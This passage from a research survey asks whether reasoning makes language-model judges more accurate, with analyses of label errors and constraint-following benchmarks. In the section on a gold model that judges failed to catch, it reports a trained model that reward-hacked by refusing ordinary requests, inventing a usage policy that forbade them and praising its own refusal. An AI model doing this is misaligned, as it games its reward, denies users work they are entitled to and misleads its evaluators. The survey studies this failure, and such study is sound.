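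P(after) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S),

where P₀ is a probability before training and "S and M" means the strategies in both sets.

A hypothetical judge counts step by step 20% of the time, works out its own answer 30% of the time and goes by its overall impression 50% of the time. If mathematics training favours the first two strategies equally, and only counting works for checking a word limit, the probability of using a working strategy on that task rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If only an overall impression works for judging a formal tone, the probability for that task falls from 0.5 to 0. If a new task has nothing in common with the training problems, training favours no strategy for it and the probabilities don't change. The formula describes training taken to its limit, so real changes would be smaller.

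Cheng and colleagues developed this model for solving tasks, and applying it to judges is an extrapolation. Still, it suggests that similarity may depend on procedure rather than subject. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also suggests this, since training on algorithmic tasks improved performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. If procedures transfer this easily, counting the words in a letter may be close enough to mathematics for reasoning to help. The training account would then predict much the same as the checking account. Only the subject-based version of the training account makes distinct predictions, so that version is used below.

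These studies almost entirely measured how well models do tasks, not how well they judge. A direct test would train copies of one base model to reason on different subjects, then compare how much reasoning improves each resulting judge on each criterion. Simply comparing judges before and after training is risky. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) took judges from successive training stages of two open models and asked them to choose between an intact story and a scrambled one. After its first stage of training, one judge chose the intact story 47% of the time when asked which was "more creative" and 97% when asked which was "better". An effect of the question's wording could therefore be mistaken for an effect of training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) adds that a model may barely work as a judge before this training. One gave only scores of 0 or 10. Any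 difference after training then reflects both learning to judge and whatever the model learned about the subject.

### How random label errors shrink a gain

Suppose a criterion is either satisfied or violated, and a judge gives the true verdict with probability a. A share e of the gold labels is wrong at random, regardless of the item or the judge's verdict. The judge matches the label if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)a, or if both are wrong, which has probability e(1 − a). Its observed accuracy is therefore

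(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

Write a₀ for the judge's true accuracy without reasoning and a₁ for its true accuracy with reasoning. Subtracting one observed accuracy from the other removes the first e, which leaves

observed gain = (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₀).

For a judge whose true accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, this gives:

| Share of wrong labels | Observed without reasoning | Observed with reasoning | Observed gain |
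|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 5% | 68% | 77% | 9 points |
| 25% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Random label errors can make a gain from reasoning too small to detect, but they cannot turn it into a loss unless more than half the labels are wrong. If reasoning lowers a judge's score by more than chance would explain, something other than random label errors must be responsible.

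Random label errors distort balanced accuracy more when violations are rare. If 100 of 1,000 criteria are truly violated and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the labels mark 140 criteria as violated, but 45 of those (32%) are actually satisfied. Of the 860 criteria marked as satisfied, only 5 (0.6%) are actually violated. The measured gain in balanced accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 0.32 − 0.006, or about 0.67. A true gain of 10 points would therefore appear as 6.7 points in balanced accuracy, but as 9 in plain accuracy.

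### Are the labels bad enough?

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in benchmarks. Stronger models normally agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones do. The method flags an item when the answers better fit a pattern in which stronger models agree with the label less often. In a separate check that drew on several strong models' opinions, GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

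The last column below shows what would remain of a 10-point gain if every flagged label were wrong and the errors were random.

| Part of the benchmark | Labels flagged | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics and code | under 1% | about 10 points |
| RewardBench, safety | 4% | 9.2 points |
| JudgeBench, coding | 3% | 9.4 points |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 7% | 8.6 points |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14% | 7.2 points |
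| RewardBench 2, factuality | 10% | 8.0 points |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 21% | 5.8 points |

The labels for JudgeBench's knowledge questions thus seem less accurate than those for mathematics, even though both come from answer keys. The labels for precise instruction following, which come from small programs, are the worst. A program can correctly find that one response literally satisfies a constraint, even though another response serves the user's request better.

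A 4% rate of random label errors is too low to explain the uneven gain. After correcting for it, the two smaller Qwen3 models' safety gains would still be below half a point, compared with about 20 points on mathematics and code.

However, the flagged errors are not random. On these items the stronger models tend to reject the label, so a judge that improves with reasoning may lose points for it. In one of Land and Bikel's examples, the labelled answer about business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Let g be the judge's true gain on correctly labelled items and g′ its true gain on mislabelled ones. Then

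observed gain = (1 − e)g − e·g′.

Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, and that reasoning adds 5 points on the correctly labelled items and 30 points on the mislabelled ones. The true gain is 4 + 6 = 10 points, but gains on mislabelled items are scored as losses, so the observed result is 4 − 6 = −2 points.

Such errors can hide only a limited gain, however. The true gain exceeds the observed gain by 2e·g′, and g′ cannot be more than 100 points. If 4% of the safety labels are wrong, they can hide at most 8 points, too few to bring safety level with mathematics and code. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the same calculation allows up to 28 hidden points, so label errors remain a possible explanation there.

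These estimates depend on the flags being roughly right. Strong models can all give the same plausible wrong answer, and their responses then look just like responses to a mislabelled item. Land and Bikel recognise this and treat the flagged items as candidates for review.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives another indication, from a small classifier, that the kind of label error matters. An independent language model's labels matched 96.5% of the gold labels, and the mismatches fell where the classifier also made mistakes. The paper estimates that random errors in 3.5% of the training labels would lower the classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while the same share of mix-ups between easily confused options would lower it by 1.3 points.

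### When judges have different priorities

Some mismatches with gold labels come from different priorities rather than mistakes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and separately on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, not counting two judges that strongly favoured one position. The researchers then kept every attribute verdict fixed and learned from the gold labels how much weight to give each attribute. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%.

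Some of the apparent inaccuracy in overall preferences is therefore disagreement about what matters. Judging each criterion separately avoids this problem, but the labels may still contain errors, because judges can disagree even about a criterion that evidence could settle in principle. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%.

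### When the judge and the label make the same mistake

If a language model produces the gold labels, a judge can match a wrong label by making the same mistake. Let C be the probability that the judge and the label are both wrong, minus the value it would have if their errors were independent. The observed accuracy becomes

e + (1 − 2e)a + 2C.

C counts twice because, at the same error rates, being wrong together more often also means being right together more often.

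Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even those from different developers. If a judge is 80% accurate, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the judge's errors have the same 0.21 correlation with the label errors, the covariance C is 0.21 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.025. The judge's observed accuracy is then 79%, compared with 74% if the errors were independent.

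This distorts the measured gain from reasoning if reasoning makes the judge's mistakes more like those in the labels. In an extreme invented case, 10% of the labels are wrong, and a judge without reasoning is 75% accurate, with mistakes that are independent of the label errors. Its observed accuracy is 70%. With reasoning, it is 80% accurate but repeats every mistake in the labels, so its observed accuracy is 90%. The observed gain is therefore 20 points, although the true gain is only 5.

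Shared mistakes are common enough for this to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer or family, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the gold labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort. Shared training could explain this, but so could raters who disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

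### A gold standard that models learned to deceive

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which one reasoning model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, supplied all the gold labels. It scored responses to a broad mix of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges of different sizes. Judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

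Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that did not reason. When the task was to choose between two responses, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 79.8% to 85.0% before this training and from 90.0% to 94.8% after it. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence that reasoning helps on open-ended tasks.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges' scores as the reward for training other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. When the judges did not reason, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model exploits flaws in the reward instead of improving. When the judges reasoned, the trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well.

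But the responses were still not good, because the Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal. When one user asked for at least 350 words on habits for success, the model claimed that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the judging prompt several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. Such responses also beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

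Reasoning judges led to the same reward hacking as judges that did not reason, unless they had been trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning. Yet on ordinary responses, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges with and without this training had almost the same agreement with the gold model, gpt-oss-120b, at 85.94 and 85.10 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100. A larger judge that did not reason scored higher, at 87.82, and the models trained with it still ended up reward hacking. Evidently, agreement figures are a poor guide to which mistakes a judge shares with its gold standard.

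The most likely explanation is that the judges learned the gold model's errors along with its reasoning, so both gave high scores to the same deceptive responses. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. In any case, a high score for an invented refusal is a label error, and a judge that agrees with it is counted as correct. When the labels come from another reasoning model, part of the measured gain from reasoning may come from closer resemblance to that model.

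### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares five criteria, three for a letter and two for a program. The first three accounts predict how much reasoning actually improves the verdict. The label account assumes that the true gain is about the same for every criterion and predicts how much of it researchers can see.

| Criterion | Solving | Checking | Training, by subject | Label |
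|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count of a letter | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain | Full gain visible |
| Formal tone of a letter | Little gain | Small gain | Little gain | Much of the gain hidden |
| Obscure fact in a letter, no evidence supplied | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Full gain visible if the labels are sound |
| Correctness of a program | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | Nearly full gain visible |
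| Readability of a program | Little gain | Small gain | Large gain | Much of the gain hidden |

Program correctness cannot distinguish between the explanations, because all four predict a clear gain. Word counts are far more useful, because a large gain there supports checking over solving and over the subject version of the training account. A large gain on readability would favour the training account. The obscure fact is a good test of the label account when researchers have sound evidence for the label that the judge does not see, because only the label account then predicts a large gain.

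Some of these entries depend on the wording of the criterion. A rule such as "use no contractions" lets a judge check part of a formal tone, and "no function longer than 30 lines" does the same for readability. The checking explanation would then predict a larger gain from reasoning on both.

### Comparing gains within one response

The test compares a judge's reasoning gains between criteria of the same responses, with two corrections. A perfect judge can score only 1 − e when a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and a higher starting accuracy leaves less room to improve. Dividing the observed gain by the distance to the highest possible score handles both:

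share of errors removed = (o₁ − o₀) / (1 − e − o₀),

where o₀ and o₁ are the observed accuracies without and with reasoning. This equals (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀), the share of the judge's true errors that reasoning removes, because the factor 1 − 2e appears above and below the line and cancels out.

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge assesses a set of letters on three criteria. Half the letters violate each criterion, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

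| | Word limit | Formal tone | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy, without → with reasoning | 70% → 88% | 71% → 78% | 62% → 63% |
| Observed gain | 18 points | 7 points | 1 point |
| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| True accuracy, without → with reasoning | 70% → 88% | 80% → 90% | 63% → 64% |
| Share of errors removed | 60% | 50% | 3% |

Before correction for label errors, reasoning seems to help more than twice as much with the word limit as with tone. After correction, the two gains are close, because the highest possible score for tone is only 85% and the judge got halfway there from its starting score. Label errors therefore explain most of the difference between these two criteria, but not the tiny gain on the obscure fact. The large gain on the word limit is evidence against both the solving explanation and the subject version of the training account.

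The answer for tone depends heavily on the estimate of e, which experts can obtain by rechecking a sample of the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a similar design, with a small expert-labelled set to measure how often a judge gives false alarms and catches real failures, and a much larger set with only the judge's labels. If experts recheck 100 tone labels and find 15 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 23%. Reasoning might then have removed only a third of the judge's errors, or all of them. With 1,000 rechecked labels and the same error rate, the estimated share of errors removed narrows to roughly 44% to 58%. The experts should also record separate error rates for satisfied and violated cases, since the simple formula fails when these differ.

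The correction cannot fix mistakes that the experts and the judge share, so the experts should not rely on a model related to the judge. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% also removes the same share of errors as raising it from 90% to 95%, although the last errors may be much harder to remove. The comparison is therefore most convincing between criteria on which the judge's true accuracy is similar at the start.

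More than one explanation can be true at once. A judge may have learned to check things step by step by practicing on mathematics. The training account would then explain where the skill came from, and the checking account would explain how the judge uses it. The same judge could solve a mathematics problem outright and count the words in a letter, while poor labels could still hide an improvement in its verdicts on tone.

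## Judging whether a response follows its constraints

Constraint following allows a direct test of whether reasoning helps judges more with checkable criteria, because the same letter can have a word limit, which is easy to check, and a required tone, which is harder to check. Several benchmarks from 2026 collect a separate verdict on each constraint. In most of their comparisons, judges that reason do better, but the improvement is much smaller than in mathematics and code.

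### Splitting an instruction into constraints

Researchers judge constraints separately by turning an instruction into a list of short questions. In one example from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the instruction is to write two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The judge must decide whether the text has exactly two sentences, whether it avoids the letter "e", and whether it is grammatical and uses real words. The gold labels are yes, no and yes. The second label is no because "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e".

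A program can count the sentences and search for the letter "e", but checking the grammar takes a reader who knows English. Reasoning could plausibly help a judge find the letter. Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a single letter, so a judge that answers immediately may overlook the "e" in "lone", while one that spells out each word first is less likely to miss it. Writing its own pair of sentences would not show the judge what is wrong with the pair it was given.

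Lee and colleagues sort their 653 constraints into eight types. The last column of the table is a rough guide and not part of the benchmark.

| Type | What the judge verifies | Number | Can a program settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Particular words, phrases or symbols | 25 | Usually |
| Numeric | Counts and limits | 76 | Usually |
| Format | Layout, such as tables or headings | 70 | Usually |
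| Component | Required information or sections | 190 | Sometimes |
| Content | The kind of text, such as a summary | 118 | Rarely |
| Faithfulness | Agreement with a supplied text | 88 | Rarely |
| Factuality or rationality | Truth and plausibility beyond that text | 99 | Rarely |
| Style | Tone, voice or persona | 51 | Rarely |

The numbers add up to 717 because 64 constraints have more than one type. Lexicon, numeric and format constraints make up about a quarter of that total, so most of what users ask for in this benchmark needs some interpretation.

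Some constraints are easy for a program and nearly impossible to judge at a glance. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, include a request for a Flesch Reading Ease score between 70 and 80. The formula is

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

A 100-word note with 8 sentences and 140 syllables scores 206.8 − 12.7 − 118.4 = 75.7, so it passes. A judge that reasons could work this out if it counted the syllables correctly.

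Even a program's verdict depends on decisions made by the people who wrote it. Purpura and colleagues wrote programs that score each response between 0 and 1, and any score of at least 0.5 counts as following the constraint. They also used code to check for "positive language", which a reader might judge quite differently.

Numeric constraints can need interpretation too. In another example from Lee and colleagues, the user asks for an age rating for a violent video game, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response is just "R-rated". A simple program would count 0 characters in the missing explanation and pass it on length. The annotators marked three requirements as violated: giving an explanation, keeping it unemotional, and staying within the length limit. A judge that misreads this one omission can therefore lose three points.

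### Four judges with reasoning on and off

MCJudgeBench contains 141 instructions. Lee and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write the responses, because stronger models tend to satisfy nearly every constraint. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". Three of them independently labelled the same tenth of the instances. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

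Each judge received the instruction, the response and the full list of constraints, and returned a label for every constraint. The researchers tested four commercial judges with reasoning both off and on. For the last column below, they ran each judge five times with some randomness and counted the constraints whose label changed at least once.

| Reasoning off → on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Unstable labels |
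|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% → 80.9% | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5% → 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7% → 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9% → 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% → 83.6% | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4% → 14.8% |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges, but Flash-Lite's accuracy fell. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 555 of the 653 labels are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be 85.0% accurate, better than every result in the table except Flash-Lite's without reasoning, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.31. With reasoning, Flash-Lite gave about 12 fewer correct labels, yet it had the largest rise in macro-F1. It probably caught more failures but also rejected more responses that were fine.

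The macro-F1 gains are fragile because only 33 labels are "partial" and that class carries a third of the weight. If a judge answers "partial" 30 times and is right 8 times, its F1 for that class is 16/63 = 0.25. Correctly changing one more "yes" to "partial" raises that to 18/64 = 0.28 and the macro-F1 by about 0.01. Two or three verdicts could produce a gain as large as Haiku's or GPT-5.2's. Still, all four judges improved, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation.

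With reasoning on, Haiku gave about 17 more correct labels in a single run with randomness turned off. But in the repeated runs, the number of constraints with unstable labels rose from about 19 to about 92. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges resolve borderline cases, which would improve some verdicts and make others less predictable.

To separate the explanations, we would need to know how much reasoning improves accuracy on each type of constraint. Lee and colleagues report only how inconsistent judges are on each type. When they reworded the prompt or the response without changing its meaning, several commercial judges were especially likely to change their verdicts on faithfulness. Verdicts on surface checks were generally more stable. This fits the idea that interpretive constraints are harder to judge reliably, but it doesn't show where reasoning improves accuracy.

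The benchmark is also too small to answer that question well. Overall, 15% of the labels are "partial" or "no". If the same share holds within each type, there are about 8 such cases for style and 4 for lexicon. Even if "partial" and "no" were combined into one class, changing one verdict on a failed lexicon constraint would move balanced accuracy by about 12 points.

### One constraint at a time or the whole list

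In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 3,486 verdicts on individual constraints, which they call rubrics. The rubrics came from earlier benchmarks, where people had written or verified them, and nine open models wrote the responses. Some of the instructions come from the same two sources as MCJudgeBench, so the two studies are not completely independent.

Pan and colleagues used a sample of these items to compare judges that answered directly with judges that wrote out their reasons first. They also compared judging one constraint at a time with judging the whole list at once.

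| Balanced accuracy (%), without → with written reasons | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint at a time | 68.95 → 77.38 | 75.47 → 82.17 |
| Whole list | 60.95 → 69.90 | 63.40 → 70.44 |

The researchers prompted two ordinary models to explain themselves, rather than using reasoning judges in the sense used here, so the results concern brief reasoning. If much of the benefit of reasoning comes from the first few sentences, comparisons between brief and long reasoning will understate that benefit.

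Judging constraints separately helped about as much as reasoning did. GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it judged one constraint at a time without giving reasons than when it reasoned about the whole list. Combining the two methods also made judges agree more. On another benchmark, three judges' scores for one model's responses ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged the whole list without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they judged each constraint separately and wrote out their reasons.

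Reasoning improved judging by nearly the same amount whether the judge had one constraint to consider or a list of them, at 8.4 against 9.0 points for Qwen and 6.7 against 7.0 for GPT-4.1. In a simple version of the checking explanation, reasoning stops the judge from forgetting items on the list. If that were the main benefit, the gain should have been much smaller with one constraint. Reasoning apparently helps judges apply a constraint as well as remember it.

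To apply a constraint, a judge has to find the relevant passage. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked people to label 305 verdicts on constraints that applied to particular parts of a document. The labelers found 78 violations. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, detected 10 of them when given the original request and the whole document. It detected 33 when given a short description of the task and only the relevant passage. Its false alarms rose from 3 to 6 among the 227 satisfied constraints, and its balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 70%.

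Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges mostly fail at finding the relevant passage, not at judging it. That seems a little strong, because Gemma still missed 45 violations when it was given the passage, and the shorter prompt also removed the other constraints. But the size of the effect suggests that reasoning could also help by getting the judge to find the passage. Quoting the passage before deciding could help a judge as much with constraints about tone as with word counts. If so, reasoning should help less once somebody has already selected the passage. Goldstein and colleagues did not vary reasoning, so their results do not test this.

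### When judges decide the labels

Language models produced the labels in RubricEval, and some of those models also appear in its rankings. Four base judges, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judged each list of constraints. Pan and colleagues discarded the constraints on which all four agreed, then had the four judge the disputed ones separately and give reasons. Constraints on which they now agreed went into the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and decided. Pan and colleagues put a constraint in the hard set if these two agreed and discarded it otherwise.

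On the hard set, o3 scored 84.8%, the highest of the twelve judges. But every label in that set is a verdict o3 had already given, so its score measures how often o3, judging alone, repeats the verdict it reached after reading four other judges' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.6%, far ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 at 59.2%, but it has the same advantage.

An earlier check against human labels gives some idea of how much this matters. On disputed cases, o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time, and the combined verdict of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 was right 85.4% of the time. If o3's errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels, it should match about 71% of the labels, but it matched 84.8%. Circularity cannot explain the whole gap, because Pan and colleagues kept only cases on which the two models agreed, and those are probably easier. But the gap is large enough that o3's lead is weak evidence of its accuracy.

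The base judges have the opposite problem, because the hard set contains only items on which the four of them disagreed. At least one judge was wrong on each item, so their average accuracy in that round could not have exceeded 75%. This helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7% and GPT-4.1 only 63.1%.

Among the judges not used for labelling, the ordinary models GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 56.0% and 63.9%, while the reasoning models o3-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.2%, 75.9% and 83.0%. This is better evidence that reasoning helps, although the models differ in many other ways and may make the same mistakes as the two reasoning models used to decide the labels.

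Circularity also affects the test of whether written reasons help. GPT-4.1 had helped to label the easy set by judging one constraint at a time and giving reasons. When it used the same method as a judge, it naturally agreed with most of those labels and scored 95.7%, compared with 86.5% when it answered directly. The results from Qwen2.5-32B are more trustworthy evidence that written reasons help, because it had no role in the labelling, though it had written some of the responses. When it judged constraints separately, giving reasons raised its balanced accuracy by 8.3 points on the easy set and 11.8 on the hard set.

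Two people also checked 160 of the final labels and agreed with 85% of them. If the other 15% were random label errors, any measured gain would be roughly 30% smaller than the true gain. Qwen's improvement from 69.0% to 77.4% would then mean that reasoning removed about half of its real errors, compared with 27% if the labels were perfect. The higher estimate assumes that the label errors are random, which is doubtful because models chose the labels by discussion.

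### The kinds of constraint where reasoning models lead

Pan and colleagues also report accuracy by kind of constraint for four judges, none of which was used in the labeling. The kinds include form (quantities, layout and order), quality (requirements such as clear sentences and correctly handled conditions) and style (including tone, language and persona). Two of the judges are ordinary models and two are reasoning models, but they do not compare the same judge with and without reasoning.

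| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B Instruct | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 67.0 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Content | 72.2 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Quality | 70.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 84.5 |
| Style | 74.7 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 86.6 |

On average, the reasoning models lead the ordinary ones by 15.1 points on form, 9.0 on content, 7.4 on quality and 5.6 on style. The lead is largest on form and smallest on style in every pairing of a reasoning model with an ordinary one. When judging whether items are in the right order, o3-mini beats GPT-4o by 28 points, but both score 79.0% on tone.

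We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps judges by letting them check responses. A judge can check the order of a list step by step, but there is no obvious way to do that when deciding whether a reply sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old, one of the benchmark's personas.

Random label errors cannot easily explain the difference. For a true lead of 15.1 points to appear as 5.6 on style, about 31% of the style labels would have to be wrong, even if the form labels were perfect. A perfect judge would then score only about 69% on style, but all four judges scored higher. Label errors could still explain the difference if the judges made some of the same mistakes as the labels, because the judges could then score above 69%.

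The bigger weakness is that the judges are different models. GPT-4o accounts for much of the gap because it is unusually poor at judging form, perhaps for causes unrelated to reasoning. The lead of gpt-oss-120b over Qwen3-235B is much more even, at 9.9 points on form and 7.4 on style, so the reasoning model may simply be a better judge overall.

Pan and colleagues list layout among the five kinds of constraint that are difficult for most judges, and suggest checking it with programs. Layout is on the list partly because they compare a judge's score on each kind of constraint with its average for the same broad group. On layout, o3-mini scored 84.9%, which is below its average for the form group but above its overall accuracy of 81.4%. Layout is not a particular weakness of reasoning judges, though programs are still the safer choice for strict layout rules.

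### A closely matched pair

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of one model, Qwen3-235B Instruct and Qwen3-235B Thinking. The developers trained these versions separately, so the comparison is less exact than switching reasoning on and off in one model, but much more exact than comparing o3-mini with GPT-4o.

The researchers took constraints from real conversations with chatbots and paired 500 of them with everyday questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every pair twice, once when told to satisfy the constraint and once when told to violate it. The instruction served as the gold label, and the researchers inspected a subset of the answers to confirm that the models had followed their instructions.

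| Correct verdicts (%) | Instruct | Thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers meant to satisfy the constraint | 84.90 | 87.90 | 3.00 |
| Answers meant to violate it | 98.10 | 98.40 | 0.30 |
| All answers | 91.50 | 93.15 | 1.65 |

Because half the answers satisfy the constraint, overall accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. The gain is 33 more correct verdicts out of 2,000, 30 of them on answers meant to satisfy the constraint.

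Violations were probably so easy to detect because of how Canaverde and colleagues made the answers. A model told to break a 100-word limit may write 300 words, whereas an ordinary response might exceed it by three. Judges in MCJudgeBench, which uses ordinary responses, had the opposite tendency and often passed constraints that the response only partly satisfied. Reasoning can do little to improve the detection of violations in SEQUOR, since the Instruct model already catches 98% of them.

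Some of the judges' apparent mistakes on answers meant to satisfy their constraints may be label errors. A model can try to satisfy a constraint and fail, and a judge that correctly rejects the answer is then marked wrong. Even the best judge in the study, GLM-4.7, rejected 8.9% of these answers. If 6% of them really failed, the highest possible overall score would be 97%, and the Thinking model would have removed 30% of the Instruct model's errors instead of 19%.

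Two further choices probably reduced the gain. The judging prompt allowed both models to reason before giving a verdict, so the Instruct model may also have reasoned. The researchers also filtered out subjective constraints, such as a request for a creative response, by keeping only those on which three judges usually agreed. The Instruct model was one of the three, so it usually agreed with the other two models on the constraints that remained.

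The filter kept at least one stylistic constraint, a demand that every response be snarky, presumably because judges can recognise snark even though no program can measure it. But Canaverde and colleagues do not report the judges' accuracy by type of constraint, so their results cannot show whether reasoning helped more with numerical constraints than with stylistic ones.

Some general benchmarks for judges include parts that use constraints programs can check, such as the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 and the IFEval part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for the models that supply rewards in training. A gain on these parts would show that reasoning helps with checkable constraints, but neither part labels the same responses for tone or clarity. Label errors may also hide much of any gain on the RewardBench 2 part, where Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the labels.

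### Is counting just another problem to solve?

All these results count against a pure solving account. The judges in RubricEval do far better than chance on tasks with countless acceptable responses, and written reasons improve their verdicts further, so the judges must be doing more than comparing each response with their own answer.

A defender of the solving account can still reply that counting letters is a problem with a single answer. On this view, every constraint is a small problem of this kind, and the judge improves because it solves more of them.

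This may well be a fair description of what happens, but it empties the account of content. Put the yes-or-no question "does the response satisfy this constraint?" into the latent-solver formula from earlier. There are only two possible answers, so k = 2, and

AUC = ½[1 + c − (1 − c)/(2 − 1)] = ½ × 2c = c.

The formula sets the judge's accuracy equal to its competence at answering the question. Here, answering the question is the same task as judging the constraint, so the formula only equates the judge's accuracy with itself.

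The solving account makes a prediction only if "solving" means doing what the user asked. Results from Purpura and colleagues suggest a way to test it. When they asked models to organise a text into lists with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 98.6% of the time, Qwen3 8B 33.6% and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 only 7.0%. If judging depends on being able to do the task, this version of DeepSeek-R1 should be very bad at judging whether somebody else's text uses dashes. Under the checking account, it could still judge this well, because it only has to look for the dashes. A stronger test would also measure whether reasoning improves a model's verdicts on constraints that reasoning does not help it satisfy.

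The subject version of the training account predicts little gain on ordinary prose, whatever the constraint. Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 8.4 points is hard to reconcile with this, since the benchmark mostly concerns general instructions rather than mathematics or code. The reasoning models' large lead on form also counts against it. But the much smaller gain in SEQUOR fits it reasonably well. Reasoning removed 19% of the errors there, compared with 83% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on mathematics and code.

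The checking account would also predict a small average gain for a mixed set of constraints. Suppose programs could settle a quarter of the constraints, and reasoning removed 60% of the judge's errors on those but only 5% on the rest. If errors were equally common on both, reasoning would remove 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 19% of all errors. These figures are invented, but they show that a judge could have the same average gain whether it improved a little everywhere or improved a lot at counting and hardly at all at recognising tone.

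The label account has less support here than for overall preferences. Lee and colleagues' kappa of 0.88 covers all types of constraint, including style and faithfulness. Purpura and colleagues had two experts check constraints that their programs could not settle, such as a consistent tone or well-supported claims, and found an agreement of 0.94. If that is the share of matching verdicts and the experts erred independently at the same rate, each was wrong about 3% of the time. Random label errors at that rate would make a true gain look only 6% smaller. People seem to agree quite well on interpretive constraints once these are written as separate questions, at least when the violations are reasonably clear.

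Labels from language models are less reliable. In the same check, the GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with the experts only 82% to 83% of the time. It also rated Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, as never contradicting itself and always having a clear purpose. Labels this lenient would hide most of the benefit of reasoning, because a judge that correctly flagged a contradiction would be marked wrong.

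## Judging the factual accuracy of long answers

A judge can tell from a note alone whether it stays within 100 words, but checking whether a claim in the note is true also requires an outside fact, which the judge must either remember or find in a document. Reasoning could help with remembering, with using the document, or with both.

### Splitting an answer into claims

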